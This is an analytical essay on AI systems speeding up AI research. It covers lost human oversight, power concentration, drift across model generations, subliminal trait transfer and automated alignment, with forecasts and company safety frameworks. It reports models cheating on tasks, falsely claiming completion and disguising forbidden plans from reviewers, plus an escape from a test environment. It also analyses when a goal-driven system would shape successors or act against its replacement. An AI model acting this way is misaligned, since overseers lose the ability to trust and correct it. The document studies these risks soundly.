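People can learn when to distrust an AI if they find out soon enough that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the AI 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

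A research lead rarely gets such quick feedback on a choice of direction, and the number of results to judge keeps growing. A lead who spends ten hours a week judging 20 results has half an hour for each. With 400 results, that falls to 90 seconds. The obvious solution is to let AI do some of the reading.

| Stage | What the lead reads | Who decides what deserves attention | Does the lead approve the work? |
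|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code and raw results | The lead | Yes |
| 2 | An AI summary and some of the raw results | Mostly the lead | Yes |
| 3 | An AI summary | The AI that wrote it | Yes |
| 4 | Only the results that an AI judge flags | The AI judge | Yes |

The company's approval records would look the same at every stage. Each change saves time and seems small, but by the end the lead chooses only among problems that an AI system has selected.

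Suppose that 40 of the 400 weekly results are wrong and that the AI judge flags 36 of them and nothing else. The lead investigates the 36, finds that the judge was right every time and trusts it more. The other four errors go unnoticed, so the lead gets feedback only on the judge's successes. Checking 20 unflagged results at random each week would turn up a missed error every four or five weeks on average. With little extra work, this would keep the lead's trust in the judge at a sensible level, as long as the lead can recognise the errors.

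Anthropic already relies on Claude to judge some of its most important evidence about Claude, including how much of the company's work Claude leads. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Users of Claude Code also review less as they gain experience. According to CFA UK's summary of an Anthropic study, new users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, which suggests that they are still watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* likewise interprets the change as users learning when oversight is needed. But on the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, so Claude increasingly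 decides when to consult people.

People may not become more careful as AI's work gets harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. A reviewer who can't follow an analysis should be willing to say so and withhold approval. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice from AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know, even when the advice is usually wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

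### Power in fewer hands

A company might avoid all of this, and its leaders might understand what their AI is doing and be able to stop it at any time. The AI would then do what those leaders want, which may be bad for everybody else.

If one analyst can keep track of 50 people, a government that wants to watch ten million needs 200,000 analysts, and has to recruit, pay and trust all of them. With capable AI, it might need a few dozen people and a data centre. Favaro and Clark also expect that the human-directed path would let people tailor manipulation to each individual on a scale no human team could match.

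Large organisations have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people refuse. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". If one employee in a thousand would expose a plan to seize power, a company that needs 10,000 people to carry it out is almost certain to include at least one who would. If AI lets 100 people do the same work, the chance falls to about 10%.

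This check on power weakens even if the AI is perfectly obedient, and its obedience is part of the reason. An AI that refused to help with an illegal seizure of power could replace some of the human objectors. But its developers would have to build in that refusal and be unable to remove it quietly, which would limit their control over the system. Full control by the people at the top may therefore conflict with safety for everyone else. Outside inspectors, laws and rival companies would also make a seizure of power harder, though people would still need time to notice what was happening.

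### Dangers that come from speed alone

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that using AI to improve AI could be extremely dangerous because it would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. His definition of recursive self-improvement includes cases where people still do almost all the work, so the dangers don't depend on a machine taking over the decisions.

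One worry is that capabilities will advance faster than safety research and the company's own deliberation. If AI makes capabilities work ten times faster but safety research only three times faster, because safety research depends more on human judgement, a year brings ten years' worth of capabilities and three years' worth of safety research. Human direction helps here, since people could assign more AI researchers to safety. The balance therefore depends on what companies choose to fund as well as on what AI can do.

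Faster progress could also mean a bigger jump from each model to the next. If a company releases a model every four months and progress becomes ten times faster, each release would contain more than three years of progress at the old pace. To keep the jumps the same size as before, the company would have to release a model every 12 days, which would leave little time to learn from any of them. Ord worries that society would lose the chance to see what moderately powerful systems do wrong before much stronger ones arrive. That chance matters because, as Conitzer notes, leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

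Governments can't speed up in the same way. Favaro and Clark point out that more intelligence can't bring an election forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. This is partly their explanation for why most people's lives would change slowly even if AI research moved very fast. But the institutions that are supposed to regulate the research face the same delays. If AI progressed at ten times the old pace, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after what used to be 20 years' worth of progress. At twice the old pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would arrive after four years' worth.

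Ord also expects acceleration to widen the leader's advantage. If two companies are six months apart and progress is ten times faster, the follower is behind by what used to be five years of progress. This could encourage the leader to try to win outright and the follower to cut corners.

Public models showed little sign of such a gap in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard in which people vote between models' answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, so people would prefer the answer from Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. But these ratings cover only released models and predate the acceleration that METR measured in the autumn. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be much further ahead than the leaderboard suggests.

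### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of society even if every company keeps control of its AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour to function. About 60% of American economic output goes to paying workers, who do much of the consumer spending that determines what companies produce.

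AI that replaces human labour would weaken people's influence over both the economy and the state. People who lost their wages would have less say over what the economy makes. A state that got most of its money from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or represented. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their place in the economy through politics.

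In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may get richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Humans could direct every decision along the way and still be unable to stop the overall shift to AI. An executive who replaces a department with AI agents may set their goals, understand their work and be able to shut them down. But if competitors have done the same, bringing the staff back could put the company out of business. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken oversight too, because companies that supervise their AI strictly would lose out to those that give it more authority. They also expect companies to stop training people for jobs that AI might soon do, which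 would leave fewer people able to take the work back.

The mechanism is plausible, but its speed and strength are unknown. Workers' share of American output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite extensive automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might be able to do those too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while much of the economy still depends on people, they keep a good deal of their leverage.

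Governments could also redistribute income, or require all companies to have human oversight at the same time so that careful ones don't lose business. Many children and pensioners already live well without working, but their societies depend on other people's work, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were necessary.

### Correcting mistakes between generations

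The best argument for human direction is that it gives people repeated chances to correct mistakes. If each new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that ten successive models all avoid one is about 35%. If reviewers catch and fix half of the flaws before release, that chance rises to about 60%. Even mediocre oversight is worth having, particularly if a flaw in one model could affect the design of its successors. But oversight works only if people have time to look for flaws and an older model to fall back on, and both are harder to ensure when new models arrive faster.

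Human judgement can also add something that AI lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm whose advice they overrode. These judges seem to have been better at picking out the facts that mattered, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

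Companies could train their reviewers to be more like the successful judges by planting known errors in the AI's work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The chatbot experiments suggest that fast and accurate feedback makes a large difference. AI could help by turning a long analysis into a few claims that a person can test. Favaro and Clark expect people and AI to build verification tools together, but they concede that it may be impossible to build tools good enough to show whether alignment is getting better or worse.

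Conitzer doubts that any explanation would be enough if AI came to think in concepts people can't grasp. A dog can show its owner whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but it can't give useful advice on whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. AI research hasn't reached that point and may never. If it does, people might want AI to take over the work of keeping AI safe. Conitzer supports some help of this kind, but warns that building a system to do all of it would be the last alignment work people did.

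## How could an AI system's own aims come to steer its successors?

An AI system that designs its successor also determines much of what the successor will aim at, whether on purpose or by accident. This could happen in three ways, only one of which requires the system to have goals of its own.

A company might ask an AI system to choose its research topics for the next three months. The system drops a project on speech and puts everything into cutting training costs. Nobody told it to do that, so it is setting the direction. But its job is to work out what the company wants, and the company can overrule it or take the job back. People often delegate to one another like this, and Drexler's AI services could do the same job without any agent that has lasting goals. The arrangement stops being delegation if nobody can take the job back in practice, even if someone still signs the approvals.

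Traits can also pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. Suppose the current model flatters its users a little and writes much of the next model's training data. The next model may flatter them too, and then write data for the one after.

Finally, a system might have a goal and build successors to serve it. In the project to train a cheaper model, an agent could weaken a safety test because the test would expose the goal the agent is trying to pass on.

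A company that finds an unwanted trait in a new model needs to know whether the model inherited it by accident or an earlier system put it there on purpose. Better tests should find an accidental trait in later models, but a system that planted one on purpose may also have found a way past the tests.

### Small errors over many generations

Even a rare accident becomes likely with enough chances. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, imagines applying an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate to one generation of AI systems after another. Accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500 (0.999^500).

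The 61% could mean two things. If each new model has a 99.9% chance of keeping the intended aims, there is a 61% chance that all 500 generations keep them. If each model keeps 99.9% of the previous one's alignment, every line of models loses about 39% of its alignment over 500 generations. The first reading is easier to work with because it is hard to say what 61% of an aim would be.

Clark's calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that nobody ever corrects one. The result changes a great deal without those assumptions:

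| Assumption | Chance that the aims are intact after 500 generations |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody corrects them | 61% |
| Errors have one shared cause, so the technique either always works or fails at once | 99.9% |
| Errors become 1% more likely with each generation | Almost zero |
| Errors are independent, but each generation brings a 10% chance of repairing an earlier one | 99% |

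Even the weak check in the last row is enough, because a repair is a hundred times as likely as a new error. But the check has to stay reliable while the models change. If the AI system that looks for errors comes from the same line of models, it may have drifted too, and the chance of a repair could fall to zero.

Five hundred generations would also take 167 years with a new model every four months, or about 16 years with one every 12 days. Clark's example is a near-term worry only if generations are very short or errors are more common. With a 1% chance of error per generation, the figure falls to about 60% after 50 generations.

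Developers can also miss a slow drift if they compare each model only with the one before. If every model differs from its parent by 1%, always in the same direction, an alarm set to sound above 2% will never sound. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding self-improvement, avoids this by comparing every model with the first, so the alarm would sound at the third successor.

One experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) suggests that errors can build on one another. A model answers a question with extra text in its prompt, then trains to respond the same way without the text. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. The extra text was only the word "Excellent", and the questions were 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely.

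On a separate set of harmful requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. Their performance in maths and instruction-following held up. Every answer in the first batch of training data was safe, so an inspector who read it would have found nothing wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra word slightly shifts the first few words of each answer, and that every round amplifies the shift.

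The drift didn't occur when the extra text was "Do not help with my request" or when the questions were randomly chosen harmless ones. It did occur with harmless questions that the researchers had picked using a search method, and in the Qwen3 family it was worse in larger models. The published figures come from the point in training when the models scored worst for safety. Each round was a small update rather than a new model, and even basic safety tests between rounds would have revealed the change. So the experiment is good evidence against assuming that errors are independent, but it doesn't show that a drift this large would escape correction.

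### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through training data in which no reader would notice it. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that it worked only when both models had started from the same pretrained network, or base model.

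The numbers carry the trait because the teacher's choices differ slightly from those it would make without the trait. Schrodi and colleagues later traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose differently. When the researchers hid these positions from the student, the transfer mostly disappeared.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to those that worry safety researchers than a harmless liking for owls. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model can win only by hacking the program, then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher had a hidden trigger that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained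 on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names.

The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also weakened when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the training instructions and 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training. The students in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA too, so those results don't show whether the effect occurs without it. However, Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its training service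 uses LoRA.

An AI model can also pass traits to another model through the scores it gives. In reinforcement learning, companies often use one AI model to judge another's answers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score a student model's lists of invented words or numbers. The student saw only the score for each of its lists. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preferences still moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

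Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also tested for transfer between families in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They trained students from two families on each other's numbers and found no transfer in either direction. The risk therefore seems greatest when a company makes several versions of a model from one base and uses one version to train or judge the next. A successor that starts from a fresh pretraining run is probably much safer from this kind of inheritance, though it could still pick up visible faults in its training data.

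### Omohundro's argument

None of these accidents requires a model to have a goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether systems that do have goals would still behave as intended after many generations of improving themselves. A year later, Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The part of his argument that bears on successors has three steps:

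1. A system with a goal chooses the actions that it expects to advance the goal.
2. Better reasoning helps with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to improve itself.
3. The system judges each possible improvement by the goal it has now, so it has a reason to reject any that would change the goal.

Suppose a system's only goal is to win at chess. One redesign would make it twice as good at chess. Another would make it ten times as capable at everything but change its goal to winning at checkers. The second redesign is worth nothing when judged by the system's current goal.

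Real goals are rarely simple. Omohundro's talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) considers a system that should play two games and so has to decide how much each one matters. He expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals by working out such trade-offs. If a developer gave a system vague instructions, it might settle the details in a way the developer didn't want and then protect the resulting goals.

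This tendency to preserve goals would protect the first system from the drift in Clark's example if its goal were right, but it would also preserve a goal that was slightly wrong. A system might still change its own goals for strategic reasons. For example, it could make itself hate giving in to blackmail so that nobody would try to blackmail it.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the system has a fairly stable goal extending beyond its present task. A model that only tries to finish its current task has no reason to influence what its successor does later. But companies want agents that can pursue a project for weeks, and training for this could also produce longer-lasting goals.

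### Trusting a smarter successor

To preserve its goal, a system still has to build a successor that shares it, which is difficult if the successor is smarter. The programmers of a strong chess engine can predict that it will beat them, but if they could predict its moves, they would play as well as it does. Similarly, a system can't check in advance everything a smarter successor would do.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a formal version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In their model, a system acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is designed to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs one by one because it can't predict what they will be, so it needs a general guarantee that anything the successor proves is true.

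To approve a successor that uses the same rules of proof, a system has to show that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can prove "if these rules prove *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. The system can approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor can approve only one with even weaker rules. A system that starts ten levels above the most basic rules could have ten generations of successors, and the last could not approve another.

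Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed attempts to get around this obstacle in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They thought real systems were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but saw proofs as the best available model of how to reason about a mind one can't predict. Today's AI models don't need formal proofs to act, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from building successors.

They would have to rely on tests, as companies do, and tests leave a practical version of the same problem. If a successor passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. That still allows for up to about 3,000 failures in a million decisions. The tests provide less assurance if the successor can distinguish them from real use, or if it meets situations they didn't cover.

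A capable system would therefore have its own alignment problem, and might decide not to build a successor. In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark raise a similar possibility, that models might be wise enough to halt development. Whether a system with its own goal would hold back depends on its alternatives. Suppose it expects to achieve 50% of its goal if it stays as it is, 90% through a successor that shares the goal, and nothing through one that doesn't. It should build the successor only if the chance that the successor will share its goal is above 56% (50/90).

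Now suppose its developers plan to replace it next month with a model that would achieve only 5% of its goal. The system then has much less to lose, so a 6% chance is enough. Competition between AI systems could have the same effect. A system could also avoid the problem by improving in ways that don't change its goal, such as running more copies of itself or getting better tools.

The argument gives some reason to expect a pause, mainly when nothing threatens the system's position, but it would be a mistake to count on one. Even if the system stopped to protect its own goal, that would slow AI progress but still leave people to deal with a system whose goal differed from theirs.

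### Letting AI do the alignment research

Many people in and around the AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of keeping its successors aligned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the best evidence so far that it can. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small open models, including flattery, deception and revealing private information. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

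For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

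The same team then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model thus helped align a stronger one, as a chain of successors would require. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other situations.

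All of this work relied on a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents would have no score to improve if a fault were new, or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on work that can't be reliably scored. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents gathers the evidence that the next one is safe. They argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Someone has to judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one, and how close a collection of studies comes to proving safety. People often get these judgments wrong, and agents trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people miss.

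Evidence from many studies is hard to combine when their errors may share a cause. Suppose ten studies find that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance rises to 20%. Copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to share assumptions, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more alike than those of human researchers. The agents would also produce far more studies than people could read.

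Scientists usually catch mistakes like these through later experiments. Here, the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous model already in use. Bowkis and colleagues consider whether developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check, or break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Neither approach has yet worked for this kind of research. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of work into a few new studies, which people would have time to examine properly.

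Conitzer calls full automation the last alignment work people would do because, once the process runs without them, the whole system is either aligned with people or it isn't, and they get no further say. He allows one possible exception, a system that simulates people faithfully enough to keep consulting them, but nobody can build one today. If companies go ahead anyway, he would rather have some automated process than none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

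Omohundro's argument implies that an automated researcher with a slightly wrong goal would judge possible repairs by that goal and might see nothing to fix. This is a problem for a defense that supporters of the plan could offer, which is that the researcher needn't be perfect as long as it repairs more errors than it makes, as in the last row of the table. The researcher would also have to treat its own aims as possibly mistaken and accept correction from people, so people would need to remain involved.

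Conitzer seems right about a complete handover. His objection is much weaker against the work of Chen, Wen and Kirchner, because people chose the faults, built the tests and could reject the results. Automating that work could leave people more time for the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The danger is that a company will treat success on the measurable faults as a reason to hand those judgements to AI too.

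### Do current models have such aims?

Current models do things their developers didn't intend. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, which one agent called "the rational move". In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so an automated reviewer would approve it.

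This behaviour is worrying, but it seems to be aimed at doing well on the task at hand. Omohundro's argument depends on the system having a goal that outlasts the task. The experiments on subliminal learning don't show such a goal, because researchers gave the teachers their traits and the students merely picked them up. The models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained became more willing to answer harmful requests, but there was no sign that they were pursuing anything. None of these studies shows a model shaping a successor to serve a lasting goal of its own.

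Existing studies don't rule out that an AI system's own aims could steer its successors. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or their behavior is obviously deceptive. That is reassuring for now, but more capable models may be less open, and Clark notes that AI systems can already detect when someone is testing them. Dubiński and colleagues tested cheating at chess and answering in French partly because more serious traits, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, are hard to produce and measure reliably.

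The monitoring in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's main experiments would also have been poorly suited to finding such an aim. It looked for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, which were the work of other copies of itself. An agent could pass on a goal without cheating, by submitting training data that improved the score and also carried the goal. A better test might look for the goal in the new model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes one such method, which identifies a trait from the changes that LoRA training makes to a student model, without access to the student's training data.

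## Which path do developers and forecasters expect, and how far can they choose it?

Favaro and Clark expect people to keep directing AI research for now. But Clark thinks AI will probably be able to do the research without people by the end of 2028. Both views could be right, because a company that can automate its research might decide not to.

### Forecasts of different events

In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark (2026) estimated a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance for 2027 at only 30% because he thought research needs some creative leaps that AI had not yet clearly made. He expected a smaller demonstration with a non-frontier model within a year or two.

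This forecast is about an ability, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported it as a 60% chance of a model "fully training its successor", which would also require a company to let it. If the 30% covers everything up to the end of 2027, Clark's numbers imply a 43% chance (30/70) that the ability arrives in 2028 if it hasn't by then. He adds that its failure to arrive by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. That seems too strong, since his own forecast gives this outcome a 40% chance, and a chip shortage or a deliberate pause could also cause it.

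OpenAI has set targets rather than made forecasts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had met the first target, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026). The intern does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting the first target on time makes the second more believable, though OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern.

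OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, says the company aims to build the automated researcher and to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Being part of the loop could mean anything from choosing the projects to signing approvals.

#### A sudden change in November

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this threshold as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI than only the world's best human researchers. That is close to Cotra's parity, so people could still contribute to the research. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than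 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with about 80% of the doubling due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

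They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
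| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in people's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic and could all be wrong for the same reason. The February date also comes from the small fraction of simulations that had predicted an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the arrival date moved later.

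Lifland and colleagues say METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.2 to 2.4. The low end of that range would remove most of the reason for the new forecast.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. Of the three milestones he distinguishes, only the point when people are functionally out of the loop concerns who directs research. The other two are the arrival of an ability and the point when human decisions can no longer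 change the outcome.

Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff in 2018, is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

#### Autonomy or speed

An older forecast covered only the speed of AI progress. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. METR's later estimate that this growth doubled at Anthropic makes those numbers look low, but it covers one company and falls short of a tripling.

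| Forecast | Event | Chance | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Speed |
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor alone by the end of 2028 | About 60% | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A goal, with no probability | Autonomy |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Likely | Autonomy |
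| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% | General ability |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Autonomy |

None of these is a forecast of runaway self-improvement, because none covers both autonomy and acceleration. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived, the friction Lambert expects could still slow progress, or the feedback could be too weak to sustain itself, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration.

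### Having the ability without using it

A company with a superhuman AI researcher could still have people choose its projects and approve its training runs. Lifland and colleagues' forecast allows for this kind of choice, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

But one company's choice to keep people in charge may not be enough if others hand over their research to AI. If four companies were able to hand over their research, and each independently had an 80% chance of keeping people in charge, the chance that all four would do so is only 41% (0.8^4). In practice, their decisions would affect one another. The first company to hand over its research would put pressure on the rest to follow, while a shared rule could keep all four from doing so.

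One such rule predates the recent forecasts. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for a ban on AI systems copying themselves, improving themselves, or building new systems at least as capable without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule doesn't limit speed, so a company on the path of compounding efficiency could obey it at any pace, provided that human approval was more than a formality.

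### What the companies have promised

In their published frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each specify when AI's contribution to AI research becomes dangerous enough to require new precautions. The table summarises OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026.

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Strong security controls |
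| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months | Development halts until the company has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a competitive cost | Stricter security and a review that also covers large-scale use inside the company |
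| Anthropic | AI fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams, roughly fitting two years of progress into one | A public report on the risks and the company's safeguards |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds cover both autonomy and speed. Anthropic's can be met through speed alone, so it is the closest of the three to being crossed. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace has doubled, though AI's contribution alone amounts to slightly less than a doubling.

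OpenAI's Critical threshold has the toughest consequence, but its speed test would give a late warning. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the old pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before it met the test. The other test, for a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning if OpenAI recognised such an agent in time.

Anthropic's policy used to commit it to stopping if it couldn't make a model safe enough. The 2026 version mostly replaces that promise with public reporting, and ties any delay to whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and thinks the risk is serious. This is more honest about competition, but crossing the threshold may now change little about what the company does next.

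The three frameworks set conditions on security, safeguards or evidence, but none requires a company to keep people in charge of choosing research. A company that met the conditions could let AI choose all of its research.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's recent record suggests how a company behaves when it reaches one of these thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, a separate, unreleased model, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

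On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

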